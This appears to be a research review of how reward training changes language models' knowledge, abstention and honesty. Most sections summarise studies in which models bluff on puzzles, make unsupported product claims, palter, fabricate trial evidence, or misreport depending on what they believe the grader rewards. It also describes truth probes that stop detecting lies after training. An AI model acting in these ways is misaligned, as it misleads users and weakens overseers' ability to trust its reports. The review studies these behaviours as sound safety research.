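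The test questions were about different facts, so the models must have learned something general about retrieving or presenting answers. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) offers related evidence from training without reward. Models trained on one way of asking about capital cities, even with wrong answers, later recalled new capitals better when asked in that way.

The evidence suggests that reward improved access to facts the models already held. It is weaker evidence on whether reward can add new facts, because the test left out every fact that the training questions covered. A model could guess the answer to a training question by luck, earn the reward and so learn a new fact. The experiment shows that a model's stated answers can change a great deal while its stored knowledge changes little. If an agent starts giving wrong answers after training on some other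 reward, it may still have the right ones stored.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to the right answer

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained an adapter for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA, and let the model reason before answering. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0.5 for a longer answer that contained it, with a small penalty for the wrong format.

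To reduce the effect of wording, Ma and Hewitt had another model extract the answer before scoring it. On this measure, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions. The change on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant. Exact matches on Natural Questions rose more, from 6.0% to 18.2%, so most of that increase came from the form of the answers.

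The model's reasoning grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in it. The trained model often reached the right answer sooner. As in the experiment without reasoning, reward helped with facts of ordinary difficulty but did little for the hardest ones.

### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

An agent that follows rules also needs to recognise when it can't tell whether a rule applies, so that it can check or ask for approval. Rewarding only correct answers discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

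Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition math problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave that reply to 30% of the unanswerable problems in one test before training and 8% afterwards. Training with a reward for math also reduced refusals on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. After training, the same Qwen model refused 9% of these questions, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 1%.

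Qwen's refusal rate rose to 85% on the math test and 99% on the factual test when a tenth of its training problems were replaced with unanswerable versions and it was rewarded for refusing them. Its accuracy on grade-school math fell from 90% to 85%. However, the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found a similar loss in Tülu 3, a family of open models with saved versions from each stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning on math and instruction following, made the models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Reward is not the only possible cause, because abstention also dropped by an average of 24% in two models that had learned to reason by imitating written examples.

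These reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models can detect that a question has no answer and still answer it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this weakness persists in newer models. The models seem to have kept the relevant knowledge but stopped acting on it. But training may affect more than the willingness to answer, since *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that rewarding only the final outcome leads to more false statements within the reasoning.

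### A reward with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, tried to preserve "I don't know" as a response by giving it a separate reward. A correct answer earned +1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. For comparison, they trained other models with a two-way reward, which gave −1 to both wrong answers and "I don't know".

Under GRPO, the two-way reward can only make "I don't know" less likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know" responses, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If the group also contains a correct answer, training discourages "I don't know" as strongly as it discourages wrong answers. With the three-way reward, an answer with probability p of being right has an average reward of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. This is higher than the reward of 0 for "I don't know" only when p is above 50%.

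Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Without access to documents, it gave these results on the test questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The three-way reward removed most of the errors and few of the correct answers. It removed more correct answers for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, whose average accuracy over four question sets fell from 22.7% to 18.6% as its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for reliability made Qwen3-4B much better at refusing unanswerable questions but noticeably worse at competition math.

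The reward also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If "I don't know" earns a, answering has a higher expected reward only when p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues set a to −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. With documents to consult, Llama's answer was "I don't know" on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of the questions. Because the rate depends so much on the reward, a drop in "I don't know" answers is weak evidence that a model has lost knowledge or become worse at judging whether its answers are correct.

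TruthRL's penalty for a wrong answer, which equals its reward for a correct one, would be far too lenient for the file agent. As with deletions, the penalty would have to be 19 times the reward for the agent to do best by calling a file idle only when it is at least 95% sure.

### When the reward concerns something else

None of these experiments shows whether training on an unrelated task reward preserves a model's factual accuracy. In the recall experiments, every update favoured true answers, so a rise in accuracy is unsurprising. An agent's task reward does not depend on most facts, and it sometimes reinforces a wrong verdict. The math experiment used an unrelated reward, but its factual test measured only refusals. A proper test would measure factual accuracy before and after training an agent on unrelated tasks.

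The tool-use experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues comes fairly close, since GRPO barely changed average scores on unrelated benchmarks. But an average can hide losses, because a model that forgets five facts and recovers five others gets the same score. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared answers question by question for almost 30 combinations of model and training. In base models trained to reason, losses were generally low, but moderate on knowledge questions and large on questions about culture.

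Harmon and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning with supervised training on reasoning because the two had similar effects, so their averages do not isolate the effect of reward. Some of the losses also had little to do with knowledge. For example, one math model trained with GRPO did badly in many categories mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

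Their correction for lucky guesses can also be too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions, both before and after training, and guesses the other 40. On average, it guesses 10 of those 40 correctly before training, then gets 7.5 of those 10 wrong after training. The correction removes only 3 of these apparent losses, leaving 4.5 even though the model has forgotten nothing.

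In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026), training on recorded tool use lowered scores on two knowledge-heavy benchmarks, but the training was supervised. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) used reinforcement learning (GRPO) on agent tasks. The final models solved 2,808 tasks, although at least three saved versions had solved each of 4,553 tasks. However, this measures lost skill at tasks, and some of the difference may be luck, since a model that solves a task only some of the time can succeed in three versions and fail in the last.

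An agent may also stop using knowledge it still has. *AdaSearch* (2025) reports that Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine, searches on every question, even those it could answer from memory. Researchers would have to take away the search tool to find out what such an agent still knows.

They could then apply the method of Yang and colleagues, sampling 128 answers to each question before and after agent training and counting "I don't know" separately. If correct answers fell from 60 samples to 10, the fact would have become harder for the model to recall. Even if correct answers disappeared, the model might not have lost the fact, because training that rewarded correct answers recovered some that had never appeared in 128 samples.

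## Experiments in which false statements earn reward

The recall experiments rewarded true answers. In a few other experiments, false statements could earn more reward than true ones, as in the file example. These experiments looked for signs that the model still represented the truth when it gave false answers.

### When a bluff pays better than an honest attempt

No number of tests can prove that a program has no bugs, so a reward for judging programs is likely to favor the verdict "correct" whenever the tests miss a bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov studied this kind of reward mainly with logic puzzles, because a program can compute the right answer to every puzzle.

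Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a goal follows from them. If p1 and p2 are facts, p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and p4 follows from p3, then p4 is derivable. If p4 instead follows only from p6, which cannot be derived, then p4 is underivable. A model that answers "underivable" must list everything that does follow, and a program checks the list. A valid list earns r and an invalid one earns 0. A model that answers "derivable" earns 1 with a valid proof and b without one. On an underivable puzzle, answering "derivable" is therefore a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, the rate at which the model's lists are valid.

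Suppose GRPO samples n answers to an underivable puzzle, and k of them are bluffs. The group's expected mean reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. Subtracting this from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives

average advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

average advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

When a group contains both a bluff and an attempt, training favours the bluff if b > pr and the attempt if pr > b, so honesty should survive when pr/b > 1.

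One model produced valid lists 77% of the time, so r had to exceed b/0.77, or about 1.3b. With b at 0.6, r had to be above 0.78. At r = 0.62, an attempt earns only 0.48 on average, compared with 0.6 for a bluff. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an average advantage of +0.06 and each attempt −0.06. This small difference was enough to change the model's behavior. It gave the honest answer to about 99% of underivable puzzles before training, and to 2% or fewer within 40 steps at these rewards.

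The file agent would face the same comparison if its developers gave it a reward of b for answering "idle", without checking the answer, and r for answering "in use" and correctly naming the program using the file. If the agent named the right program 77% of the time, equal rewards would favour calling files idle.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, which included puzzles of two difficulties, two code models and a math task where "I don't know" was the safe answer. No run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as 20% honesty or less, though some code runs were still recovering when training stopped. Many of the measured thresholds come from single runs, and the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion weights. They left out the usual division by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that including it would move the threshold for the 77% model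 to about r = b, but they did not train a model that way.

### The race and the early dip

The threshold assumes that p stays fixed, but training can raise it, because rewarding only valid lists makes the model better at writing them. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov trained other copies with a lottery that gave reward r to a random 77% of "underivable" answers, whether or not the list was valid. At the start of training, an "underivable" answer earns the same average reward under both schemes, but the lottery doesn't reward the model for writing valid lists more often.

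In the next runs, pr/b was 0.95, slightly below the threshold. To recover, the model had to raise p from 0.77 to above 0.81 before bluffs replaced the attempts it was learning from. All four copies trained with the checker became much less honest at first, and one fell to 6%, but after 160 steps they were 68–85% honest and p had reached about 0.86. All four lottery copies ended at 1% honesty or less. At a ratio of 0.80, the copies trained with the checker collapsed too, because they stopped making attempts before they had improved enough.

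This suggests rewarding honest answers generously at first and reducing that reward once the model has improved. On harder puzzles, a model first trained with rewards only for valid proofs and lists stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Without that initial training, the same later rewards reduced honesty to 4–15% before it partly recovered.

Runs slightly above the threshold have a different problem. The training set also contains derivable puzzles, for which "derivable" is the right answer. Rewarding it there makes the model say it more often on underivable puzzles as well. A training step therefore increases honesty only if

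p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on underivable puzzles, weighted towards those where the model still gives both answers. κ measures the pull from the derivable puzzles relative to that from the underivable ones. It starts large and shrinks as the model settles on "derivable" for the derivable puzzles, because a group whose answers all have the same verdict no longer pushes the verdict either way. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94% in the early evaluations, then rose to 94–98%.

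The dip was deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that one model recognised fell from 66% to zero after 30 steps and had recovered to only 39% after 100. Leaving correct programs out of training removed the dip, but within 30 steps the model classified every correct program as buggy. Rewarding bug detection too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 3, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74%.

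These side effects suggest that reward mostly made the model more inclined towards one verdict in general. Measurements on the puzzle model support this, because before reinforcement learning, an update on derivable puzzles moved the verdict on underivable ones about as far as an update on other underivable puzzles did. A model could acquire such an inclination and still be able to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones.

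### A probe fitted before training

To find out whether it could, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe to the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the probe predicted whether the easier puzzles were derivable with 99% accuracy. Each underivable puzzle had a derivable twin with the same facts, the same number of rules and the same length, so the probe could not rely on those features.

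They then froze the probe and applied it to ten collapsed copies of the model, which answered "derivable" on at least 99% of underivable puzzles. The frozen probe scored a random derivable puzzle higher than a random underivable one 92–99% of the time, depending on the copy. (This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.) New probes fitted to the collapsed copies were 97.5–98.8% accurate.

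The scores themselves had moved, however. The frozen probe labels a puzzle "derivable" if its score is above 0. In copies that stayed honest, underivable puzzles averaged between −9 and −18. In the collapsed copies, they averaged between +2 and +13, while derivable puzzles averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff, the probe therefore labelled 55–98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the model did. Anyone using it as a lie detector would have missed most of the bluffs and would have needed some puzzles with known answers to find a better cutoff.

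One possible explanation is that the probe measures a mixture of the truth and the answer the model is about to give. Before training, the two almost always agreed, so fitting the probe could not separate them. After the collapse, the model's upcoming answer was always "derivable", which could have raised the scores of underivable puzzles. The remaining gap between derivable and underivable puzzles would then reflect the truth.

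The reward may also have helped preserve that gap. A valid proof earned 1 and an unproved "derivable" only 0.6, so the model still gained from finding proofs, which exist only for derivable goals. An agent that earns the same reward for deleting any file gains nothing from working out whether the file is in use, so its training might do less to preserve that knowledge.

The results were somewhat weaker on the harder puzzles, where the probe started at 90% accuracy and had an AUROC of about 0.90 to 0.95 in the collapsed copies. All the probe results come from one 3-billion-weight model on an artificial task, and the probe read activity at only one token. Bottman and Oblomkov did not alter the activity to test whether the surviving distinction could restore honest answers.

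### Claims that stop following beliefs

Another approach is to ask a model what it believes and compare the answer with what it tells a customer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this in a simulated online shop. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. The assistant could see a list of each product's features, while the customer could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. In different versions of each scenario, the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, as lacking it, or with no information about it.

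Liang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. To measure the assistant's claim, they had another language model read the reply and decide whether it presented the feature as present, absent or uncertain. To measure its belief, they asked the assistant a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the first token of the answer. They combined the two in a "Bullshit Index":

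BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here p is the probability the assistant gives to a statement, y is 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. An index of 0 means claims exactly follow or exactly reverse beliefs, and an index of 1 means the two are unrelated.

Training made Llama-3-8b far more likely to say that the product had the feature:

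| What the product list said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The index rose by 0.285, and Cramér's V, which measures the association between the product list and the claims on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. In one example, a customer wanted an OLED television, and the list did not give the screen type for two of the three models. Before training, the assistant said so. Afterwards, it said these two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

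Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. The index gives this some support. Suppose an assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to half of a set of statements and 0.1 to the rest, and calls only the first half true. Its index is 0. If it starts calling 80% of the second half true as well, the index rises to 0.67 without any change in belief. If its beliefs had changed to match its new claims, the index would have stayed low.

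But the index would also rise if the beliefs turned into random noise, so a rise doesn't by itself show that they stayed accurate. Showing that would require comparing the beliefs with the product list before and after training. The multiple-choice answer is also a stated belief, which training could distort. And because the facts were in the prompt, the assistant only had to read them, whereas a file agent often has to estimate a risk from incomplete evidence. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would do this.

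Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A single instance of paltering became almost twice as damaging to customers' decisions. Even a perfect test of whether each sentence is true would miss paltering. For example, a file agent could write that nobody has edited a file for a year and leave out that a program reads it every night.

### Fabrication under a reward for persuasion

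Rewarding a model for changing someone's mind can encourage it even more directly to make things up. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to act as prosecutors in trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The prosecutor's prompt included an instruction to be honest about what it presented.

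Over 100 steps of GRPO against a sceptical juror, the average number of fabricated claims per game rose from about one to more than six. One prosecutor, for example, cited surveillance video from a pub. Fabrications also became more common in two settings the models had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

The design made lying unusually effective, because the juror's prompt said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The Qwen model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. People agreed with 95% of its judgments about misaligned tactics in 30 games, but none of those games involved the models trained on persuasion alone, which fabricated the most.

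Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own fabrications. They collected fabricated claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked each saved version of the model whether the claims were true. Later versions accepted more of the same fabrications than earlier ones did. The models were also more likely to accept a claim when a judge asked about it mid-trial than when they saw only the case and the evidence. The fabrications became more obvious over training, since any one version accepted fewer of the late ones than of the early ones.

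This looks like a belief that shifts in use, but every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more willing to say "true" would produce the same result. The logic puzzles show how that can happen, since their scores moved past the cutoff while true and false remained distinguishable. Adding genuine evidence to the test would show whether later versions had become worse at telling genuine from fabricated evidence. In the middle of the trial, a model trained to persuade may also have recognised the fabrication and lied to the judge.

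Wei and colleagues added a second objective that trained the prosecutors to tell fabricated claims from real evidence. The prosecutors became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but still used about as many misaligned tactics, such as inventing evidence or pressuring the juror, as models trained without this objective. Penalising the tactics directly cut their use by more than half and made the prosecutors somewhat less persuasive, but did not noticeably improve their ability to identify fabrications.

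*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a similar loss of recognition in agents optimised to win by deceiving. Agents based on Gemini and Qwen identified only 67% and 70% of their own deceptions, whereas agents optimised neutrally or for honesty identified all of theirs. These figures come from the agents' self-assessments, in which an agent optimised for deception may also deceive. Howe and Carroll found a similar drift in reasoning, as models trained against a written set of principles increasingly reasoned their way around it.

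### Telling a false report from a changed belief

A model may give a false answer while its knowledge stays intact, or its belief may change whenever it is doing the task. Changing the incentive so that the false answer earns nothing should bring back the true answer in the first case, but the false answer should persist in the second.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports such a test on two checkpoints from the line of models that includes OpenAI's o3, one from early in reinforcement learning and one from late. The researchers gave each checkpoint different beliefs about what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint broke promises 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, far less than when it believed the opposite. The early checkpoint's behaviour changed much less. The late checkpoint's willingness to falsify regulatory reports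 also depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. A model that can switch like this must still have access to the truth, so the result favours the explanation that the model misreports what it believes, rather than that its beliefs have changed, at least in these tasks.

Asking the model in a neutral setting gives weaker evidence, because a prompt can change what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a belief measured in one context still holds in another. If a file agent says "30%" in an interview and "2%" while cleaning up a disk, it may be lying during the clean-up or estimating differently there. To tell which, researchers would have to read its internal activity during the clean-up.

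Training can eliminate internal signs of disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document followed a tag stating a fact and was written as if that fact were true. They then used GRPO to reward the model for acting on a tagged fact without mentioning the tag. To look for hidden disbelief, they translated activity in the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In the original model, these words were much stronger when the tag held a false fact than when it held no fact. After training, they were no stronger for false facts than for true ones, even for facts the model had never trained on.

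This differs from the logic puzzles, where a trace of the truth survived. Reward probably didn't cause the difference, because the signal had already disappeared after the fine-tuning on documents, before any reinforcement learning. The absence of such words doesn't prove belief either. When users challenged the false facts, the model gave them up more readily than models fine-tuned on a single fact did. Sutradhar and Roger warn that their reward trained the model directly against one of their measures of belief, which makes that measure harder to trust. A truth probe would also become harder to trust if developers rewarded an agent for satisfying it.

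The evidence that models keep their knowledge when false statements earn reward is stronger than the evidence that they lose it, at least after short training on tasks where the model can work out the truth or read it in the prompt. The persuasion study is the best evidence that they lose it, but it did not distinguish between a model that has become worse at recognizing the truth and one that has become more willing to say "true".

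Even intact knowledge may not be enough to apply a rule with a numerical limit. Suppose training lowered a file agent's internal estimate from 30% to 4% for one file and from 1% to 0.1% for another. A probe would still rank the two files correctly, so its AUROC would not change, but the agent would now judge both deletions to be within the 5% limit.

A full test would check the probe's calibration as well as its ranking, using activity recorded while the agent is deciding. Researchers would also offer the agent choices that reward only accuracy, and alter the activity to see whether the deletions change. If the honest estimate were still there, a recalibrated probe could supply the figure for the rule. If the estimate had changed, the developers would have to retrain it or get the figure from a separate predictor.

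## Experiments that train beliefs or decisions alone

Retraining an agent's estimates helps only if the agent then uses them to make decisions. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by training one copy of a small model to estimate probabilities and another to make decisions, then measuring how each kind of training affected the other skill.

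### Splitting the cost of a bad decision

Sun and colleagues used problems whose true probabilities they could calculate, and they told the model the penalty for each type of mistake. In one task, the model decides whether to issue a hail warning. Suppose the true chance of hail is 30%, and a false alarm and a missed storm each carry a penalty of 5. Warning has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and not warning has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the model should not warn.

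Total regret is the expected cost of the model's action minus that of the best action, both calculated with the true probability. It has two parts:

total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra cost, compared with the best action, of the action that the model's stated probability implies. If the stated probability is 60%, the implied action is to warn, so the belief loss is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. Sun and colleagues divide this by the largest regret the problem allows, here 5, to get 0.4. The optimisation residual is the cost of the model's actual action minus the cost of the implied one, on the same scale. If the model warns, the residual is 0 and the total regret is 0.4. If it stays silent, the residual is −0.4 and the total regret is 0, which means the model acted correctly but based its action on something other than its stated belief.

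Belief loss counts only errors that would change the decision. Stating 45% would add nothing to the loss here, because the model should stay silent at any figure below 50%. In general, the model should warn when the chance of hail is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed hailstorm. Sun and colleagues varied the costs so that this threshold took nine values, from 10% to 90%.

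Choices at several thresholds also reveal a belief, much like the either-or questions used to extract a world model from an agent. A model that warns at thresholds up to 30% and stays silent from 40% acts as if the chance of hail is between those figures. On the hardest version of an artificial task, GPT-5.5 with reasoning changed its choice at most once across the thresholds in every case. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B without reasoning did so in only 44.5% of cases. In the others it switched back and forth, so no single probability could explain its choices.

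A residual can mean that the model applied the costs badly or that it decided using a different estimate from the one it stated. To tell these apart, Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 its own stated probability without the evidence and asked it to choose. With reasoning, it always chose the action that probability implied, compared with 98.4% of the time when it estimated and decided in separate conversations. The small mismatch in the separate conversations therefore came mainly from using a different estimate. Without reasoning, it chose the implied action about 87% of the time in both tests, so it probably had trouble applying the costs.

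### Four kinds of training

Sun and colleagues then trained adapters for Qwen3-8B using GRPO. Belief-only training gave a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities. Decision-only training gave a reward of 1 minus the total regret. Mixed training used each of these rewards for half of the examples. In sequential training, the model stated a probability and then chose an action in the same conversation. It earned the first reward for stating an accurate probability and the second for choosing the action that probability implied.

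The experiment trained a separate adapter for each of three tasks. In the artificial task, the model was given 300 past cases with five yes-or-no features and was asked about a new case. In the weather task, it was given a description of atmospheric conditions and was asked about hail. In the clinical task, it was given a patient's notes and was asked whether to investigate further for a respiratory infection. The true probabilities came from known statistical models.

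This table shows how training changed regret when the model estimated and decided in separate conversations:

| Training | Artificial: total regret | Artificial: belief loss | Hail: total regret | Hail: belief loss | Clinical: total regret | Clinical: belief loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | −0.031 | −0.045 | −0.024 | −0.125 | −0.025 | −0.079 |
| Decision-only | −0.015 | −0.013 | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.180 | −0.035 |
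| Mixed | −0.042 | −0.048 | −0.159 | −0.136 | −0.153 | −0.069 |
| Sequential | −0.041 | −0.046 | −0.008 | −0.136 | −0.042 | −0.076 |

On the hail and patient tasks, training only decisions or only beliefs (the stated probabilities) greatly improved whichever was trained but only slightly improved the other. For example, belief-only training on the hail task reduced belief loss by 0.125 but total regret by only 0.024. On the artificial task, more of the improvement carried over to the untrained one.

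The contrast was sharper in Llama 3.1 8B. Decision-only training lowered its total regret on the hail task by 0.126 but its belief loss by only 0.002. Belief-only training did not clearly improve its decisions on the artificial and clinical tasks, and made its separate hail decisions worse by 0.228. The 0.228 figure may be unreliable, because belief loss fell by 0.466 in the same row but by only 0.053 in a second test that used the same prompt for the estimate.

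The original models may have handled costs badly, and learning to handle them better would lower regret without changing any belief. The better decisions therefore don't prove that the models had learned a better estimate without stating it. However, after decision-only training on the clinical task, Qwen also made better decisions when it could defer, an option absent from its training.

Decision-only training did not make stated beliefs significantly less accurate in either model. This is mildly reassuring, but the test conditions were favourable because the reward was based on the true probability, so a false estimate could never earn more than an honest one, and the models did not have to state an estimate before deciding. The file agent does have to state an estimate first, and a false one can earn it more reward.

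### Insulation or incoherence

The stated beliefs might have stayed the same because they were insulated, meaning that the model used its estimate to make decisions but the reward for decisions did not alter the estimate. Or the model might have been incoherent, meaning that its stated probabilities played no part in its decisions, so the reward was unlikely to change them. A 5% limit would not restrain an incoherent agent, because it could write an honest 30% and then delete the file for some other reason.

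When Qwen estimated and decided in separate conversations, it looked mostly incoherent. If its decisions had drawn on the same estimate, improving the estimate should have improved the decisions by a similar amount. Sun and colleagues also ran a two-turn test, in which the model stated its probability first and could still see it when deciding. In that test, belief-only training lowered total regret by 0.111 on the hail task, almost as much as it lowered belief loss, and by 0.037 on the clinical task, about half as much as it lowered belief loss. So the model could use its estimate after writing it down, but seems not to have relied on it much otherwise.

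Decision-only training helped less in the two-turn test, where it reduced total regret on the hail task by 0.032 instead of 0.184. This was partly because the untrained model already made better decisions in this format, which left less room for improvement. But the trained model may also have gone back to relying on a stated estimate that training had barely improved. A developer who trains an agent on decisions alone and later makes it state an estimate first, so that a rule can use the figure, could lose some of the benefit of that training.

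Mixed training worked well both in the two-turn test and in separate conversations. Sequential training lowered total regret on the hail task by 0.122 in the two-turn test but by only 0.008 in separate conversations, where the model's decisions also matched its stated beliefs less often than before training. The model had learned to act on an estimate already stated in the conversation, but not to use the same estimate across conversations.

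Sequential training is still useful for the file problem because it rewards each turn separately. An agent trained this way would not be rewarded for writing "2%" merely because that estimate allowed a deletion. But the weights are still shared, so the reward for the action could still affect the estimate. Under sequential training, Qwen's estimates improved about as much as under belief-only training. On the artificial task, however, Llama's belief loss fell by only about 0.01, compared with 0.05 under belief-only training, which may indicate interference.

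### Do capable models act on what they state?

More capable models appear to be more coherent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each of nine models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for decisions.

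Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They required that a higher number make the model more likely to act. For the most capable models, a number inferred from one kind of answer correctly ranked pairs of cases on the other kind about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided more than 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and they often required a higher probability before acting when the same problem was presented as a bet.

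Other studies have found gaps between what models state and how they act. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* that well-calibrated statements of confidence don't necessarily lead to consistent actions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's goals. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has about an outcome, an observer who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from the model's decision.

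Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses the disease in 50 of them. If 30 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50 have it, the 40% figure is right on average. But the diagnoses show that the model could partly distinguish patients with the disease from those without it, which its identical estimates did not reflect.

Yamin and colleagues found extra information of this kind in all 16 combinations of four medical tasks and four model settings. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction was only about 5–6% for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high or minimal reasoning, and two of these three reductions were not clearly different from zero.

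Noise could produce such a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the model has two beliefs or is hiding one. Yamin and colleagues obtained the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so each may carry its own noise, and two noisy readings from the same thermometer predict the temperature better than one does. Smolin and Wilder measured this kind of noise by having two models reason about a case five times, then state a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent's estimate in an interview can therefore differ from the one it acts on even when it reports both honestly.

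A model can also pass the test while misreporting its probabilities. Yamin and colleagues add a second condition, that the model's choices shift consistently as its stated probability rises. But an agent that halved every probability before writing it down would meet both conditions, because halving preserves the information in the probabilities and their order. To catch this, a tester would have to compare the figures with known outcomes, as with a truth probe.

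Greater coherence makes it easier to apply a rule to a model's stated estimate, but it could also make reward training more likely to distort that estimate. If the statement and the decision both depend on one internal estimate, training that changes the decision may also change the statement. The independence that Sun and colleagues found in models with 8 billion weights might therefore not hold in larger models.

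### Teaching an agent to act on its stated belief

Reward can also make a model more coherent. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained three small models that take images and text. The models played games in which an agent gathers evidence about a hidden answer and decides when to stop. In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. Before each action, the agent writes a belief line listing the answers it considers possible, such as cups 2 and 4. Before this training, when the evidence was insufficient and the line named several answers, the models still guessed 3–68% of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

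The simulator has the rules of each game, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer from what the agent has seen. Sin and colleagues used these probabilities in a method they call reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs. It scores each action by how likely a teacher with the exact probabilities would be to choose it. With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0, and guessing scores −7.42 whether or not the guess is right. A reward for correct final answers would reinforce half of these guesses. Their method's reward never depends on the belief line, although each update trains that line along with the action.

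After training, the agents guessed on only 0.1–2.2% of such turns. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points across the three models and three sets of tasks, because the agents more often had good evidence when they answered. Given the same evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before.

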